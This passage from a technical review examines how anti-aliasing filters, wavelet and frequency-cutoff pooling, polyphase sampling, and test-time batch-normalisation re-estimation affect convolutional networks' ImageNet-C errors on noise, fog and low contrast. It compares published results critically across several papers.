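All three filters reduce errors on noise, as predicted. Bin-5 also reduces errors on pixelation (from 55.24% to 50.81%) and JPEG compression (from 46.32% to 42.84%), which likewise add false fine detail. However, Tri-3 has slightly lower error than Bin-5 on all three types of noise, even though the calculation for a single filter shows that Bin-5 removes more noise at each downsampling step. These gaps of 0.3 to 0.7 points could be due to chance, or Bin-5 could lose enough useful detail to cancel its advantage.

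Error on low-contrast images fell by about 3 points with Tri-3 and Bin-5, which is surprising because a filter doesn't restore a faded picture's contrast. One possible reason is that the other weights adapt to the filters during training, so the network relies on different features. Another is rounding in the image file. The most severe setting shrinks the picture's contrast to a twentieth while the rounding errors stay the same size, so they act like noise, which a filter can average out. Zhang's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

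In fog, Rect-2 makes the network slightly worse, Tri-3 lowers the error by only 0.2 points, and Bin-5 lowers it by 2.8. Tri-3 gained 3.2 points on contrast, so even within this benchmark, a large improvement on low contrast does not guarantee one in fog. Bin-5 might do better than Tri-3 because it weakens the fine grain of ImageNet-C's artificial fog more. Uniform haze has no such grain, so an improvement that came from weakening it would not carry over.

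### Separating robustness from clean accuracy

The filters also improved clean accuracy, which could explain part of the gain on corrupted images. Subtracting clean error from corrupted error gives the accuracy still lost to each corruption.

| Points of accuracy lost from clean | Unmodified | Rect-2 | Tri-3 | Bin-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 41.4 |
| Fog | 30.8 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 28.9 |
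| Contrast | 37.4 | 37.1 | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 36.7 | 36.4 | 35.2 | 35.2 |

On this measure, Bin-5 makes the network more robust to fog, noise and contrast changes. Tri-3 helps with noise and contrast but increases the accuracy loss in fog by half a point, because it improves clean accuracy more than accuracy in fog.

Subtracting clean error from corrupted error may overstate how much the filters improve robustness. The unmodified network gets 61% of corrupted images wrong and 24% of clean ones. A change that corrected one mistake in 25 on both kinds of image would take 2.4 points off the corrupted error but only 1 point off the clean error. The gap would shrink even though the change had nothing to do with corruption. Bin-5 comes close to this pattern overall, with clean error falling by 3.7% of its original value and mCE by 4.0%, so by this proportional measure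 there is almost no general gain in robustness.

Error still falls more on some individual corruptions than on clean images. With Bin-5, it falls by 6.4% for Gaussian noise and by 5.1% for both fog and contrast, compared with 3.7% for clean images. With Tri-3, it falls by 7.0% for noise, 5.2% for contrast and 0.4% for fog, compared with 2.8% for clean images. With Rect-2, it falls by 4.2% for noise and 1.6% for contrast, compared with 2.7% for clean images, but rises for fog. Only the gain on noise therefore holds for all three filters under both measures.

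Blur-pooling can also be compared with making a network deeper. In *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with the same code. The deeper network had 1.48 points more clean accuracy and an mCE 4.2 points lower, a reduction of 2.9 points of mCE for each point of clean accuracy gained. For Zhang's Bin-5 network, the reduction was 3.4 points. The two rates are similar, so blur-pooling's overall score is roughly what one would expect from extra layers that raised clean accuracy by the same amount.

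Zhang also used ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of short image sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The flip rate measures how often the network's top prediction changes along a sequence. Averaged over ten kinds of change, it fell from 7.92% to 6.90% with Bin-5. It fell most, by 22%, on shifted images, which the method was designed to handle. Under Gaussian noise it fell from 14.04% to 12.39%, although Rect-2 left it almost unchanged at 14.08%. Under changing brightness it rose slightly, from 3.03% to 3.15%.

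A low flip rate is useful in a camera system, because labels that change from frame to frame are hard for later software to use. But it doesn't measure whether the labels are correct, so a network that labelled a lorry "sky" in every frame would have a flip rate of zero. ImageNet-P has no fog or contrast sequences, so these results add evidence only about noise.

### A baseline that already did well in fog

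Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a much lower corruption error in fog, 50 for their anti-aliased ResNet-50. Their main comparison is with the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich published, at 66, and Zhang's network, at 63. On its own, that comparison suggests that well-placed filters remove a quarter of the errors in fog.

Nearly all of this difference was there before they added any filters. In an appendix to the same paper, an unmodified ResNet-50 that they trained with their own code scores 51 in fog. That network trained for 180 epochs (passes through the training photographs), whereas the anti-aliased one trained for 90. The earlier version of the work, *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues, 2020), includes an unmodified network also trained for 90 epochs, which scores 50, the same as with filters.

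| ResNet-50 | Clean error | Gaussian noise CE | Fog CE | Contrast CE | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Hendrycks and Dietterich | 23.9% | 80 | 66 | 71 | 76.7 |
| Zhang's, with filters | 23.0% | 73 | 63 | 68 | 73.4 |
| Vasconcelos baseline, 90 epochs | 23.5% | 69 | 50 | 66 | 71.4 |
| Vasconcelos with filters, 90 epochs | 22.5% | 68 | 50 | 66 | 70.0 |
| Vasconcelos baseline, 180 epochs | 22.6% | 70 | 51 | 66 | 71.2 |

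The anti-aliased network's mCE is 6.7 points below the published baseline's. The same-codebase baseline is already 5.3 points lower, so the filters account for the other 1.4. The filters made no measurable difference on fog and contrast. Rounding to whole numbers could hide a change of up to about 0.8 points of ordinary error there, but clean error fell by a full point, so the loss from clean to foggy or low-contrast images did not shrink and probably grew. Proportionally, clean error fell by 4.3% and mCE by only 2.0%.

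The 180-epoch baseline has almost the same clean error as the anti-aliased network (22.6% against 22.5%), so comparing them shows whether the filters add robustness at equal clean accuracy. The anti-aliased network's mCE is 1.2 points lower, with error 2 points lower on Gaussian noise, 1 point lower on fog and the same on contrast. Doubling the training time cut the baseline's clean error by 0.9 points but its mCE by only 0.2. Robustness evidently does not improve in fixed proportion to clean accuracy, since extra layers improved both in Lee and colleagues' test, while extra training improved mainly clean accuracy.

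Frost alone accounts for about a third of the remaining mCE improvement between the two 90-epoch networks, with its CE falling from 69 to 62. When filters are at only one or two of the three locations, the CE for frost is between 67 and 69. Perhaps robustness to frost improves only when all the filters are present, but one unusual training run would produce the same pattern.

It is unclear why the baseline did so much better in fog than the published network when its clean error was only 0.4 points lower. The code alone does not obviously explain the difference, because Lee and colleagues also built on the official ResNet code for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and their unmodified ResNet-50 had an mCE of about 76, close to the published value. The test images may differ. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue offers a regenerated copy of ImageNet-C, and its version notes list corrections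 to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding. If Vasconcelos and colleagues tested on such a copy, their scores are not comparable with published ones.

The pattern across corruptions fits that suspicion. Compared with the published network, their baseline is 16 points better on fog, 11 on Gaussian noise and 10 on JPEG compression, but 3 points worse on pixelation and 2 worse on motion blur. Different images could easily produce such an uneven pattern, but so could different training settings. Comparisons within their tables remain valid as long as every network was tested on the same images.

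### Which filters made the difference

According to the argument about placement, filters matter most on the strided skip connections, where the network cannot learn its own. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested each location separately on ImageNet-C, again after 90 epochs of training.

| Location of the filters | Clean error | Gaussian noise CE | Fog CE | Contrast CE | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
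| None | 23.5% | 69 | 50 | 66 | 71.4 |
| Strided skip connections | 22.9% | 68 | 50 | 66 | 70.9 |
| Strided convolutions inside blocks | 23.2% | 70 | 50 | 66 | 71.6 |
| Max-pooling | 23.4% | 70 | 51 | 67 | 72.0 |
| Skip connections and strided convolutions | 22.5% | 69 | 50 | 64 | 70.9 |
| All three | 22.5% | 68 | 50 | 66 | 70.0 |

Filters at the skip connections worked best among the single locations, as the argument predicts. Filters at max-pooling or inside the blocks lowered clean error but slightly raised the mCE, so a filter can improve performance on clean photographs without making the network more robust. None of the five arrangements changed the error on fog by more than a point. The error on contrast improved only with filters at the skip connections and strided convolutions, and adding a max-pooling filter removed that improvement. Vasconcelos and colleagues write in their caption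 that anti-aliasing lowers the errors on all corruptions except pixelation and blur, but these numbers don't support so broad a claim.

They also tested whether clean accuracy improved because of reduced aliasing or because blurring widens the receptive field, the area of the image that each value in a feature map draws on. They trained a variant that blurs and subsamples before the trainable convolution, which widens the receptive field further. At the strided convolutions inside blocks, this variant reached 76.64% clean accuracy, against 76.88% for the normal arrangement and 76.49% with no filter. At max-pooling, it reached 74.88%, against 76.56%. A wider receptive field is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. At the skip connections, accuracy was similar whether a 3-wide blur came before the convolution (77.05%), after it (77.15%) or both (77.02%). These figures are averages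 of three runs, which makes them more reliable than the ImageNet-C scores.

The filters' gain in clean accuracy can also look larger when training is short. The anti-aliased network led by about one point after 90 epochs but, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, by 0.4 points after 180 (77.76% against 77.36%). Their tables have no ImageNet-C results for the anti-aliased network after 180 epochs without augmentation, so it isn't known whether the small gain in robustness shrinks too.

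On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs in the same categories, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 65.2%, about as much as on the original clean images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and other renditions, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 25.2%, while Zhang's design scored 24.1%. Neither set includes controlled haze or noise, but the results do not suggest a large general gain in robustness.

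### Can data augmentation do the same job?

Data augmentation alters training photographs at random so that a network learns to cope with variety. It requires no extra computation when the finished network runs, so a filter is worth adding only if it provides something that augmentation does not. Vasconcelos and colleagues claim that a filter does, because augmentation alone cannot prevent aliasing in common architectures.

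They used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and shears. They kept 10 of its 14 operations, leaving out changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness because these resemble corruptions in the test. They trained all the networks below for 180 epochs. Swish is a smoother alternative to ReLU that creates fewer high frequencies.

| Training and architecture | Clean error | Gaussian noise CE | Fog CE | Contrast CE | mCE |
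|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.6% | 70 | 51 | 66 | 71.2 |
| RandAugment | 22.8% | 60 | 44 | 57 | 67.4 |
| RandAugment and filters | 21.6% | 59 | 41 | 55 | 65.5 |
| RandAugment and Swish | 21.9% | 61 | 42 | 55 | 66.9 |
| RandAugment, Swish and filters | 21.2% | 60 | 41 | 55 | 64.9 |

RandAugment alone is far more effective than filters alone. When the results are converted to ordinary error rates, it lowers error by about 9 percentage points on Gaussian noise, 8 on low contrast and 6 in fog. Clean error does not improve, so these gains cannot come from a generally more accurate network. A developer who could choose only one of the two methods for these three corruptions should choose augmentation.

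Adding filters to the augmented network lowers the CE by another 3 points for fog and 2 for contrast, or roughly 2.5 and 1.7 points of ordinary error. Clean error also falls by 1.2 points. Beyond that, error falls by about 1.3 points for fog and 0.5 for contrast, and rounding alone could account for the contrast figure. Noise error falls by only 0.9 points, less than clean error, whereas the theory predicts that filters should help most with noise.

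The fog result also depends on the activation function. With Swish in place of ReLU, the augmented network scores 42 in fog and 55 on contrast without filters. Adding filters improves the fog score by only 1 point and leaves the contrast score unchanged, although it still lowers the mCE by 2 points. The benefits of Swish and the filters seem to partly overlap, which is plausible if both work by reducing high frequencies inside the network.

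Part of the claim that augmentation can't replace anti-aliasing follows from simple mathematics, since a 1×1 convolution at stride 2 cannot blur, whatever images the network trains on. But Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that earlier layers could smooth their outputs before they reach the skip connection. An augmented network might learn to do this, and accuracy scores do not show whether it has. Finding out would require measuring aliasing inside the augmented network, as Ribeiro and Schön did in an ordinary ResNet-34.

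The experiments support only the claim that filters still improved a ResNet-50 after one form of augmentation. Stronger or different augmentation might still make the filters unnecessary. The result for EfficientNet-B0, which has no strided skip connections, also limits the claim. With RandAugment, filters raised its clean accuracy from 76.98% to 77.17%, a difference not much larger than the reported spreads of 0.14 and 0.10 points.

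Lee and colleagues provide a second comparison of the two methods in a ResNet-50 that already had several other improvements. Filters lowered its mCE from 55.20 to 54.12. AutoAugment, a related method that learns which image operations to apply, then lowered it to 48.89, a reduction about five times as large. Some of that larger gain may come from training on images similar to the test images, because AutoAugment's operations include changes of contrast and brightness.

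### Replications and repeated runs

Lee and colleagues found that blur-pooling raised the clean accuracy of a plain ResNet-50 from 76.30% to 76.81% with a 5-wide filter and 76.83% with a 3-wide one, a gain close to Zhang's. Removing the filters from the skip connections made no difference (76.84%), which conflicts with Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that filters there gave the largest gain. Lee and colleagues followed Zhang's method and kept the other filters in place, which may explain part of the disagreement. The 5-wide filters cut the number of images processed per second from 536 to 422, and the 3-wide ones cut it to 456. With 3-wide filters at the strided convolutions only, the network processed 519 images per second and scored 76.67%.

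Their most elaborate network provides only weak evidence on whether the filters improve robustness. Adding them reduced clean error by 1.4% and mCE by 2.0%, both in relative terms. But the network already used average pooling, itself a blur, on its skip connections, so the filters could help it less than they would an ordinary ResNet. When Lee and colleagues added that average pooling, along with two other small changes, clean accuracy rose by half a point and mCE rose from 75.55 to 75.73. They don't report separate results for noise, fog and contrast.

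Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024) provide a more detailed replication in *PushPull-Net*, which uses both blur designs as baselines for a new method. They trained a plain ResNet-50, Zhang's version and the Vasconcelos version with the same recipe, so neither design benefited from a better codebase. The table gives each network's error on ImageNet-C divided by the plain network's, so 0.97 means 3% fewer errors.

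| Corruption | Zhang's design | Vasconcelos design |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Fog | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Contrast | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Brightness | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Pixelation | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| JPEG compression | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Mean of all 15 | 0.962 | 0.938 |

Zhang's design reduces each of the 15 errors by 2% to 6%. Such an even improvement looks more like a generally better network than protection against noise. The Vasconcelos design fits the theory much better, with large gains on noise, pixelation and compression and none on contrast or brightness. Yet in Vasconcelos and colleagues' own 90-epoch test, the same design improved by only 1 point on Gaussian noise and worsened by 1 point on pixelation. Training here lasted only 20 epochs, and filters may matter more in a network that has had less time to learn smooth kernels.

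The ranking also reverses on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs. On Gaussian noise, Zhang's design made 15% fewer errors than the plain network, and the Vasconcelos design made 6% more. Because the benefit changes sign between datasets, it is a poor basis for predicting performance on a third, such as images from a vehicle's camera.

More recently, Kim and colleagues tested which of the filters protect against noise. They compared an ordinary ResNet with one that used average pooling in place of max-pooling near the input and another that used average pooling at every downsampling step. Both modified networks were clearly more robust than the ordinary one, but the second was only marginally more robust than the first, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the pooling near the input causes most of the difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that their max-pooling filter did not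 help with noise, but both results could be right. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the maximum and blurred its output, whereas Kim and colleagues removed the maximum altogether, and a later blur cannot undo the upward bias that max-pooling gives to noisy values.

The version of the released networks matters for anyone repeating Zhang's experiment. According to the notes for the code package, PyPI's *antialiased cnns*, Zhang stopped training the anti-aliased networks from scratch in October 2020. The newer ones start from the baseline's trained weights and are trained further, which Zhang reports gives better results. Because they have had more training than the baseline, comparing the two no longer isolates the effect of the filters.

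The largest remaining gap in this evidence is how much the ImageNet-C results vary by chance between runs. Chance is a minor concern for clean accuracy, which Vasconcelos and colleagues measured over three runs as 76.49% ± 0.06 without filters and 77.47% ± 0.12 with them. On ImageNet-C, however, they tested only the run with the median clean accuracy and reported no spread, and that run may not be typical on foggy images.

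Accuracy on corrupted images may vary more between runs than clean accuracy does. When Kim and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet with different kinds of pooling on a small set of pet photographs, they reported spreads of 0.3 to 0.8 points on clean validation images and 1.5 to 2.1 points on noisy ones. Spreads are probably smaller on ImageNet, which is far larger, but the published ImageNet-C tables don't report them. Zhang's 4-point gains on noise are convincingly large, especially as all three filters show gains. The 2.8-point gain in fog appears with only one of the three filters and is absent from the 90-epoch comparison by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Several training runs of both networks, with separate results for fog, would be needed to tell whether Bin-5 caused the fog gain.

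## Experiments with other architectural changes

Zhang's blur-pooling uses the same fixed filter at every downsampling step. Other designs replace it with wavelets, learned filters, or an exact cutoff in the frequency domain. All of these smooth the feature map, so sampling theory again predicts that they will reduce noise but have no direct effect on faded contrast. Batch normalisation rescales feature maps, so changing it is a more direct way to deal with lost contrast.

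### Wavelet downsampling

A wavelet transform splits a feature map into four maps, each half as wide and half as high. One is a smoothed copy, and the other three hold horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2020) introduces WaveCNet, which applies this transform and keeps only the smoothed map. This step replaces max-pooling and average pooling. WaveCNet also changes each strided convolution to stride 1 and applies the same step after it.

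Three of Li and colleagues' wavelets use the same family of weights as Zhang's filters, apart from a constant factor: 1, 1 (Haar); 1, 2, 1 (Cohen 2.2); and 1, 3, 3, 1 (Cohen 3.3). Li and colleagues nonetheless call Zhang's filters ad hoc. Zhang takes the maximum before blurring, whereas WaveCNet doesn't take a maximum. Leaving out the maximum should help with noise, because taking it pushes noisy values upward.

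The table gives corruption errors (CE) before and after the change, using the 1, 2, 1 filter.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Gaussian noise CE | Fog CE | Contrast CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +1.9 points | 87.2 → 80.2 | 78.5 → 74.0 | 78.3 → 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | +1.0 | 81.4 → 76.9 | 69.3 → 67.3 | 71.8 → 69.9 |
| ResNet-101 | +1.0 | 73.6 → 64.3 | 62.1 → 60.2 | 66.8 → 62.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | +0.7 | 80.8 → 76.2 | 70.2 → 66.2 | 74.1 → 69.5 |

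The noise score improves most in all four networks. In ResNet-50, it falls from 79.8 to 76.1 (lower is better), but the modified network scores 69.3 on fog and 72.3 on contrast. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich published has the same noise score as this baseline and scores 66 on fog and 71 on contrast, so the wavelet probably made both slightly worse. The baselines use the weights that PyTorch distributes, and Li and colleagues trained their modified networks with PyTorch's standard code, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

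Results with longer, asymmetric wavelets help separate gains in robustness from gains in clean accuracy. With a ten-wide Daubechies filter, ResNet-34's clean accuracy barely changed (+0.1 points), but its noise CE fell from 81.4 to 72.8, while its fog CE rose by 1.4 and its contrast CE by 0.7. In ResNet-18, the same filter lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points, and again noise CE improved while fog and contrast CE got worse. Filtering therefore seems to help with noise even when it does not improve the network overall. The gains on fog and contrast in the table may come mostly from better clean accuracy.

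These scores also give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. In ResNet-34, Daubechies filters of width 8, 10 and 12 give noise CEs of 78.2, 72.8 and 80.9. Nothing in the theory explains why width 10 should be so much better, so a single training run could easily be off by several points. Some of ResNet-101's 9-point gain on noise may be due to chance, since the Haar and 1, 3, 3, 1 filters gained only 3 to 4 points.

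Discarding high frequencies, the usual explanation, can't be the whole reason that wavelet networks resist noise. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that keeps all four wavelet maps, including the detail that carries most of the noise. Its mean CE over the three types of noise was between 80 and 84, depending on the wavelet, against 89 for the unmodified network. With three of the six wavelets, it did better than the version that discards the detail. It has almost twice as many weights, which may account for part of this. Removing max-pooling may also help, as may the extra channels, which let a network undo aliasing.

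### Filters that adapt to the image or the layer

A fixed filter blurs a noisy background and a sharp outline equally. In *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020) have the network predict a separate filter for each position and each of eight groups of channels. A small convolution produces nine numbers per position, and a softmax function makes them positive and sum to one. The resulting filter can range from no blur to a plain average. The trained network blurred busy texture most and smooth background least.

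With identical training settings, these filters raised ResNet-101's clean accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0%, compared with 78.4% for a fixed 3-wide blur. On video frames from ImageNet VID, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 69.9%. Zou and colleagues did not use ImageNet-C, but Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021) later tested the filters on it alongside their own design in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*.

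Hossain and colleagues found that deeper feature maps have a larger share of high frequencies. Their DAB-pool therefore applies a Gaussian blur whose strength adjusts during training, and each downsampling step must blur more than the one before. They combine it with a new activation function, AA-ReLU, which matches ReLU up to a learned threshold and then gradually levels off at twice that threshold. This limits the large values that noise can produce.

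The table shows their plain error rates for ResNet-101, averaged over the five severities. The last row uses a method that recalculates batch normalisation's statistics.

| Design | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 22.6% | 68.9% | 54.1% | 60.9% |
| Fixed blur (Bin-5) | 22.6% | 64.5% | 50.2% | 59.9% |
| Content-adaptive filters | 20.7% | 65.3% | 49.9% | 59.7% |
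| Wavelet (1, 3, 3, 1) | 21.8% | 66.3% | 54.0% | 60.1% |
| DAB-pool with AA-ReLU | 18.6% | 61.5% | 47.9% | 59.4% |
| Corrected batch-normalisation statistics | 22.8% | 67.1% | 54.9% | 60.5% |

No design lowers the error on low-contrast images by more than 1.5 points, which fits the theory. DAB-pool lowers clean error by 4.1 points but low-contrast error by only 1.5, so the accuracy lost to low contrast grows by 2.6 points. The losses to noise and fog shrink by 3.4 and 2.2 points. Content-adaptive filters do no better on noise than the fixed blur, even though they were designed partly to blur noisy areas more strongly.

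It isn't clear how much of DAB-pool's gain comes from the blur, because Hossain and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C only in combination with AA-ReLU. The first blur, which receives the noise from the image, is initially the weakest. It leaves 64% of the noise's standard deviation, compared with 37.5% for Tri-3, although training can strengthen it. Kim and colleagues found that pooling near the input matters most for noise, so much of the gain may come from the activation function.

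Hossain and colleagues' baseline also looks too weak. Li and colleagues' scores for an unmodified ResNet-101 with the same clean accuracy convert to errors of about 65% on noise, 51% in fog and 57% on contrast. Hossain and colleagues' baseline is 3 to 4 points worse on each, and close to what Zhang reported for the smaller ResNet-50. Compared with Li and colleagues' baseline, DAB-pool would still reduce error on noise and fog by 3 to 4 points, but would increase it on contrast.

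### Cutting off high frequencies exactly

Zhang's filters weaken frequencies above the Nyquist limit without removing them all. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) removes them completely. FLC Pooling takes the Fourier transform of a feature map, keeps only the quarter of the frequencies that the downsampled map can hold, and transforms the result back. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) had already proved that a related design gives the best possible reconstruction of the original map. Like any perfect anti-aliasing filter, FLC Pooling halves the standard deviation of white noise but can't restore contrast.

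Abruptly cutting off high frequencies creates ripples, called ringing, beside sharp edges. ASAP, a later version by Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, reduces ringing by fading out the higher frequencies before the cut.

Both papers give corruption results only as averages, with no separate figures for noise, fog and contrast. These averages depend heavily on how the networks were trained. In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, FLC Pooling raised the corrupted accuracy of a Preact-ResNet-18 from 74.4% to 74.7%. The 2023 tests used the same type of network but half as many training epochs and a different loss function. In those tests, FLC Pooling raised accuracy from 75.7% to 78.3%, and ASAP raised it to 78.9%. The 2023 figures are averages of five runs with spreads of 0.5 to 0.7 points, so the gain over the baseline is real for that training setup, but ASAP's lead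 over FLC Pooling could be due to chance. MobileNet-v2 gained almost nothing from either method.

The measured gains on ImageNet are much larger, but much of the improvement could come from differences in training. ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 40.8% to 50.5% with FLC Pooling and 50.8% with ASAP. The baseline was PyTorch's ready-made network, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the other two themselves, one run each. Vasconcelos and colleagues' network was 5 points of mCE better than the published one even without architectural changes. Training an unmodified ResNet-50 on ImageNet in the same codebase as the modified networks would show how much of the gain comes from the architecture.

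### Shift invariance without blurring

Much of this research began with the problem that shifting an image by one pixel can change a network's prediction. Stability under shifts and robustness to corruption are different properties, so solving one completely would not necessarily solve the other.

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, solve the shift problem without blur. Downsampling a row by two can keep either the even or the odd positions. An ordinary network always keeps the first set, so it reduces the row 0, 3, 1, 2 to 0 and 1. If the row moves by one position and wraps around, it becomes 2, 0, 3, 1, and the network keeps 2 and 3 instead. Adaptive polyphase sampling keeps the set with the larger sum of squares, which is 3 and 2 in both cases. In two dimensions, it chooses from four sets. A network that uses this sampling and averages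 over all positions at the end gives exactly the same answer after any shift that wraps around the edges.

Blurring can't achieve this, even with a perfect filter. The two blurred outputs still differ slightly, and ReLU enlarges these differences by setting some values to zero and not others.

Polyphase sampling does not reduce noise. Each value it keeps has its original noise, and noise can change which set has the larger sum. Aliasing also remains, and Chaman and Dokmanić suggest adding a slight blur to reduce it. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022), which trains the network to choose the set, points out that a network that always outputs zeros is also perfectly shift-invariant.

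Measurements show that an architectural change can make a network much more consistent under image shifts with little gain on corrupted images, or the reverse, so a manufacturer can't use a shift test in place of tests in haze or noise. In the 2022 tests by Grabinski and colleagues, FLC Pooling raised the share of predictions that stayed the same under shifts from 86.5% to 94.5%, but raised accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.3 points. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a network that padded image borders differently was only 0.1 points more consistent under diagonal shifts than the baseline, yet its average error on corrupted images was 2.2 points lower. WaveCNet gained 0.9 points of consistency and only 0.1 points on corrupted images.

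### Why batch normalisation fails when contrast falls

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ from each channel and divides the result by a standard deviation σ. During training, it calculates both from the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored values calculated from clean photographs.

Suppose a first-layer kernel detects edges, so its weights add up to zero. If the output on a clean picture is z, contrast reduction changes it to c·z. With the stored values, the layer calculates

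(c·z − μ)/σ

so at c = 0.05 the differences between positions are 20 times too small. The later layers then receive values that they rarely or never met in training. If the layer instead measures its statistics on the faded pictures, it finds a mean of c·μ and a standard deviation of c·σ, and calculates

(c·z − c·μ)/(c·σ) = (z − μ)/σ

This is the clean value, apart from rounding errors in the image file. The same method works for haze if every point has the same transmission and airlight. In the earlier example, the coat's edge shrinks from 0.40 to 0.09 at 50 m, below the threshold of 0.10. Re-estimation divides by the transmission, which brings the edge back to 0.40 but increases the noise by the same factor, so the edge is no clearer against the noise.

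Re-estimating the normalization statistics helps less when noise is an image's only corruption. Noise makes the outputs vary more, and dividing by a larger standard deviation brings them back to the expected range but shrinks the image's signal along with the noise. Filtering and re-estimation therefore address different problems, and a network could in principle use both.

### Re-estimating the statistics at test time

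Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C without retraining any weights. To make small batches usable, they mix the stored statistics with the new ones:

mean = (N·μ_stored + n·μ_new)/(N + n)

Here n is the number of test images in the batch, and N sets how much weight the stored values get. The variance follows the same formula.

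For ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 76.7 to 71.4 with a single image, 65.0 with eight, and 62.2 with all 50,000 images of the same corruption and severity. The full drop of 14.5 points is far more than the 3 points that Zhang's Bin-5 filter gained. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 ready-made networks tested improved, typically by about 10 points. The method also helps networks already trained with strong data augmentation. With AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, the mCE fell from 65.3 to 51.0.

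These are averages over all 15 corruptions, and Schneider and colleagues give the individual results in their supplementary material. Hossain and colleagues tested a version from *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), which reports a significant improvement. In their test, ResNet-101's error fell by 1.8 points on noise and 0.4 on contrast, but rose by 0.8 in fog. Its average error rose by 1.1 points, whereas Schneider and colleagues found that its mCE fell by 9.9 points, from 69.0 to 59.1. The algebra implies a large gain on contrast, so Hossain and colleagues may have used unsuitable batches. They don't describe how they formed them.

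Without the stored values (N = 0), Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images just to match the unadapted network, because statistics from a few images are unreliable. Adding the stored values fixes that, but it corrects noise much better than lost contrast, because an average of a large and a small variance stays close to the large one. Suppose N = 16, with eight test images and a clean variance of 1. If noise has raised the variance to 10, the outputs start out 3.2 times too spread out, and the mixed statistics reduce this to 1.6 times. If contrast has fallen to c = 0.05, the outputs start at 5% of their proper size and rise only to 6%.

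Mixed batches cause a similar problem. If half the images are clean and half have c = 0.05, the shared standard deviation is about 0.7 times the clean one. The faded images then reach only 7% of their proper strength, while the clean ones reach 1.4 times theirs.

Re-estimation is attractive for driving because, as Schneider and colleagues argue, a car meets the same weather for many frames in a row. But those frames also show the same street, so 32 frames of an empty road would give the statistics of an empty road, whereas ImageNet batches contain a wide variety of objects. Real haze also varies with distance. In the 100 m fog, a factor that restores the contrast of an object 50 m away makes the contrast of one at 10 m more than three times too strong. ImageNet-C's fog uses one transmission for the whole picture, and every batch in these tests has a single severity, so the benchmark's fog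 scores probably overstate what re-estimation can do on a road.

The benefit also disappears in networks trained on much more data. For networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, using new statistics changed one network's mCE only from 51.7 to 51.6 and worsened a larger network's from 45.7 to 47.3.

Group normalisation calculates its statistics from each image separately instead of from a batch. A ResNet-50 using group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4, better than with ordinary batch normalisation (76.7) but much worse than with the adapted version (62.2). A network with no normalisation layers scored 72.0. The stored statistics therefore seem to be part of the problem, and measuring each image separately doesn't obviously help.

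### Newer tests and vision transformers

Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, applied the low-pass idea in training instead of the architecture. They added a penalty that trains the first three layers of a ResNet-18 to respond similarly to an image and to a blurred copy of it. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on blurred images but fell from 45.1% to 44.8% on Gaussian noise, from 70.8% to 68.8% on fog and from 53.8% to 52.6% on low-contrast images. Training a network to tolerate blur evidently doesn't protect it from noise the way blurring its feature maps does.

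All these experiments used convolutional networks, but many current image models are vision transformers. A standard vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, often 16 pixels square, and multiplies each by a matrix. This is the same as a convolution with a 16-pixel-wide kernel and a stride of 16. By the Nyquist condition, only waves longer than 32 pixels would avoid aliasing, so nearly all the detail in a patch aliases.

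Downsampling an image into patches without blurring it first need not harm a vision transformer. A colour patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a common size of transformer maps them to 768 outputs. The embedding matrix can therefore keep all the information, much as extra channels do in a convolutional network, whereas blurring down to the Nyquist limit first would destroy most of it. The kernels are also wide enough to learn to average pixels, which could cut noise to a sixteenth. A standard transformer doesn't downsample again after the patch embedding, so there are fewer places where a filter could help than in ResNet-50.

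Transformers usually rescale each patch's values using statistics from that patch alone, which should undo some of the contrast loss even where haze varies with distance. The correction is only partial because the network first adds a position code to each patch, and this code doesn't weaken as the image loses contrast. These are predictions from the arithmetic, and testing them would require training the same transformer with and without a filter and reporting results for noise, fog and contrast separately.

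### What the designs cost

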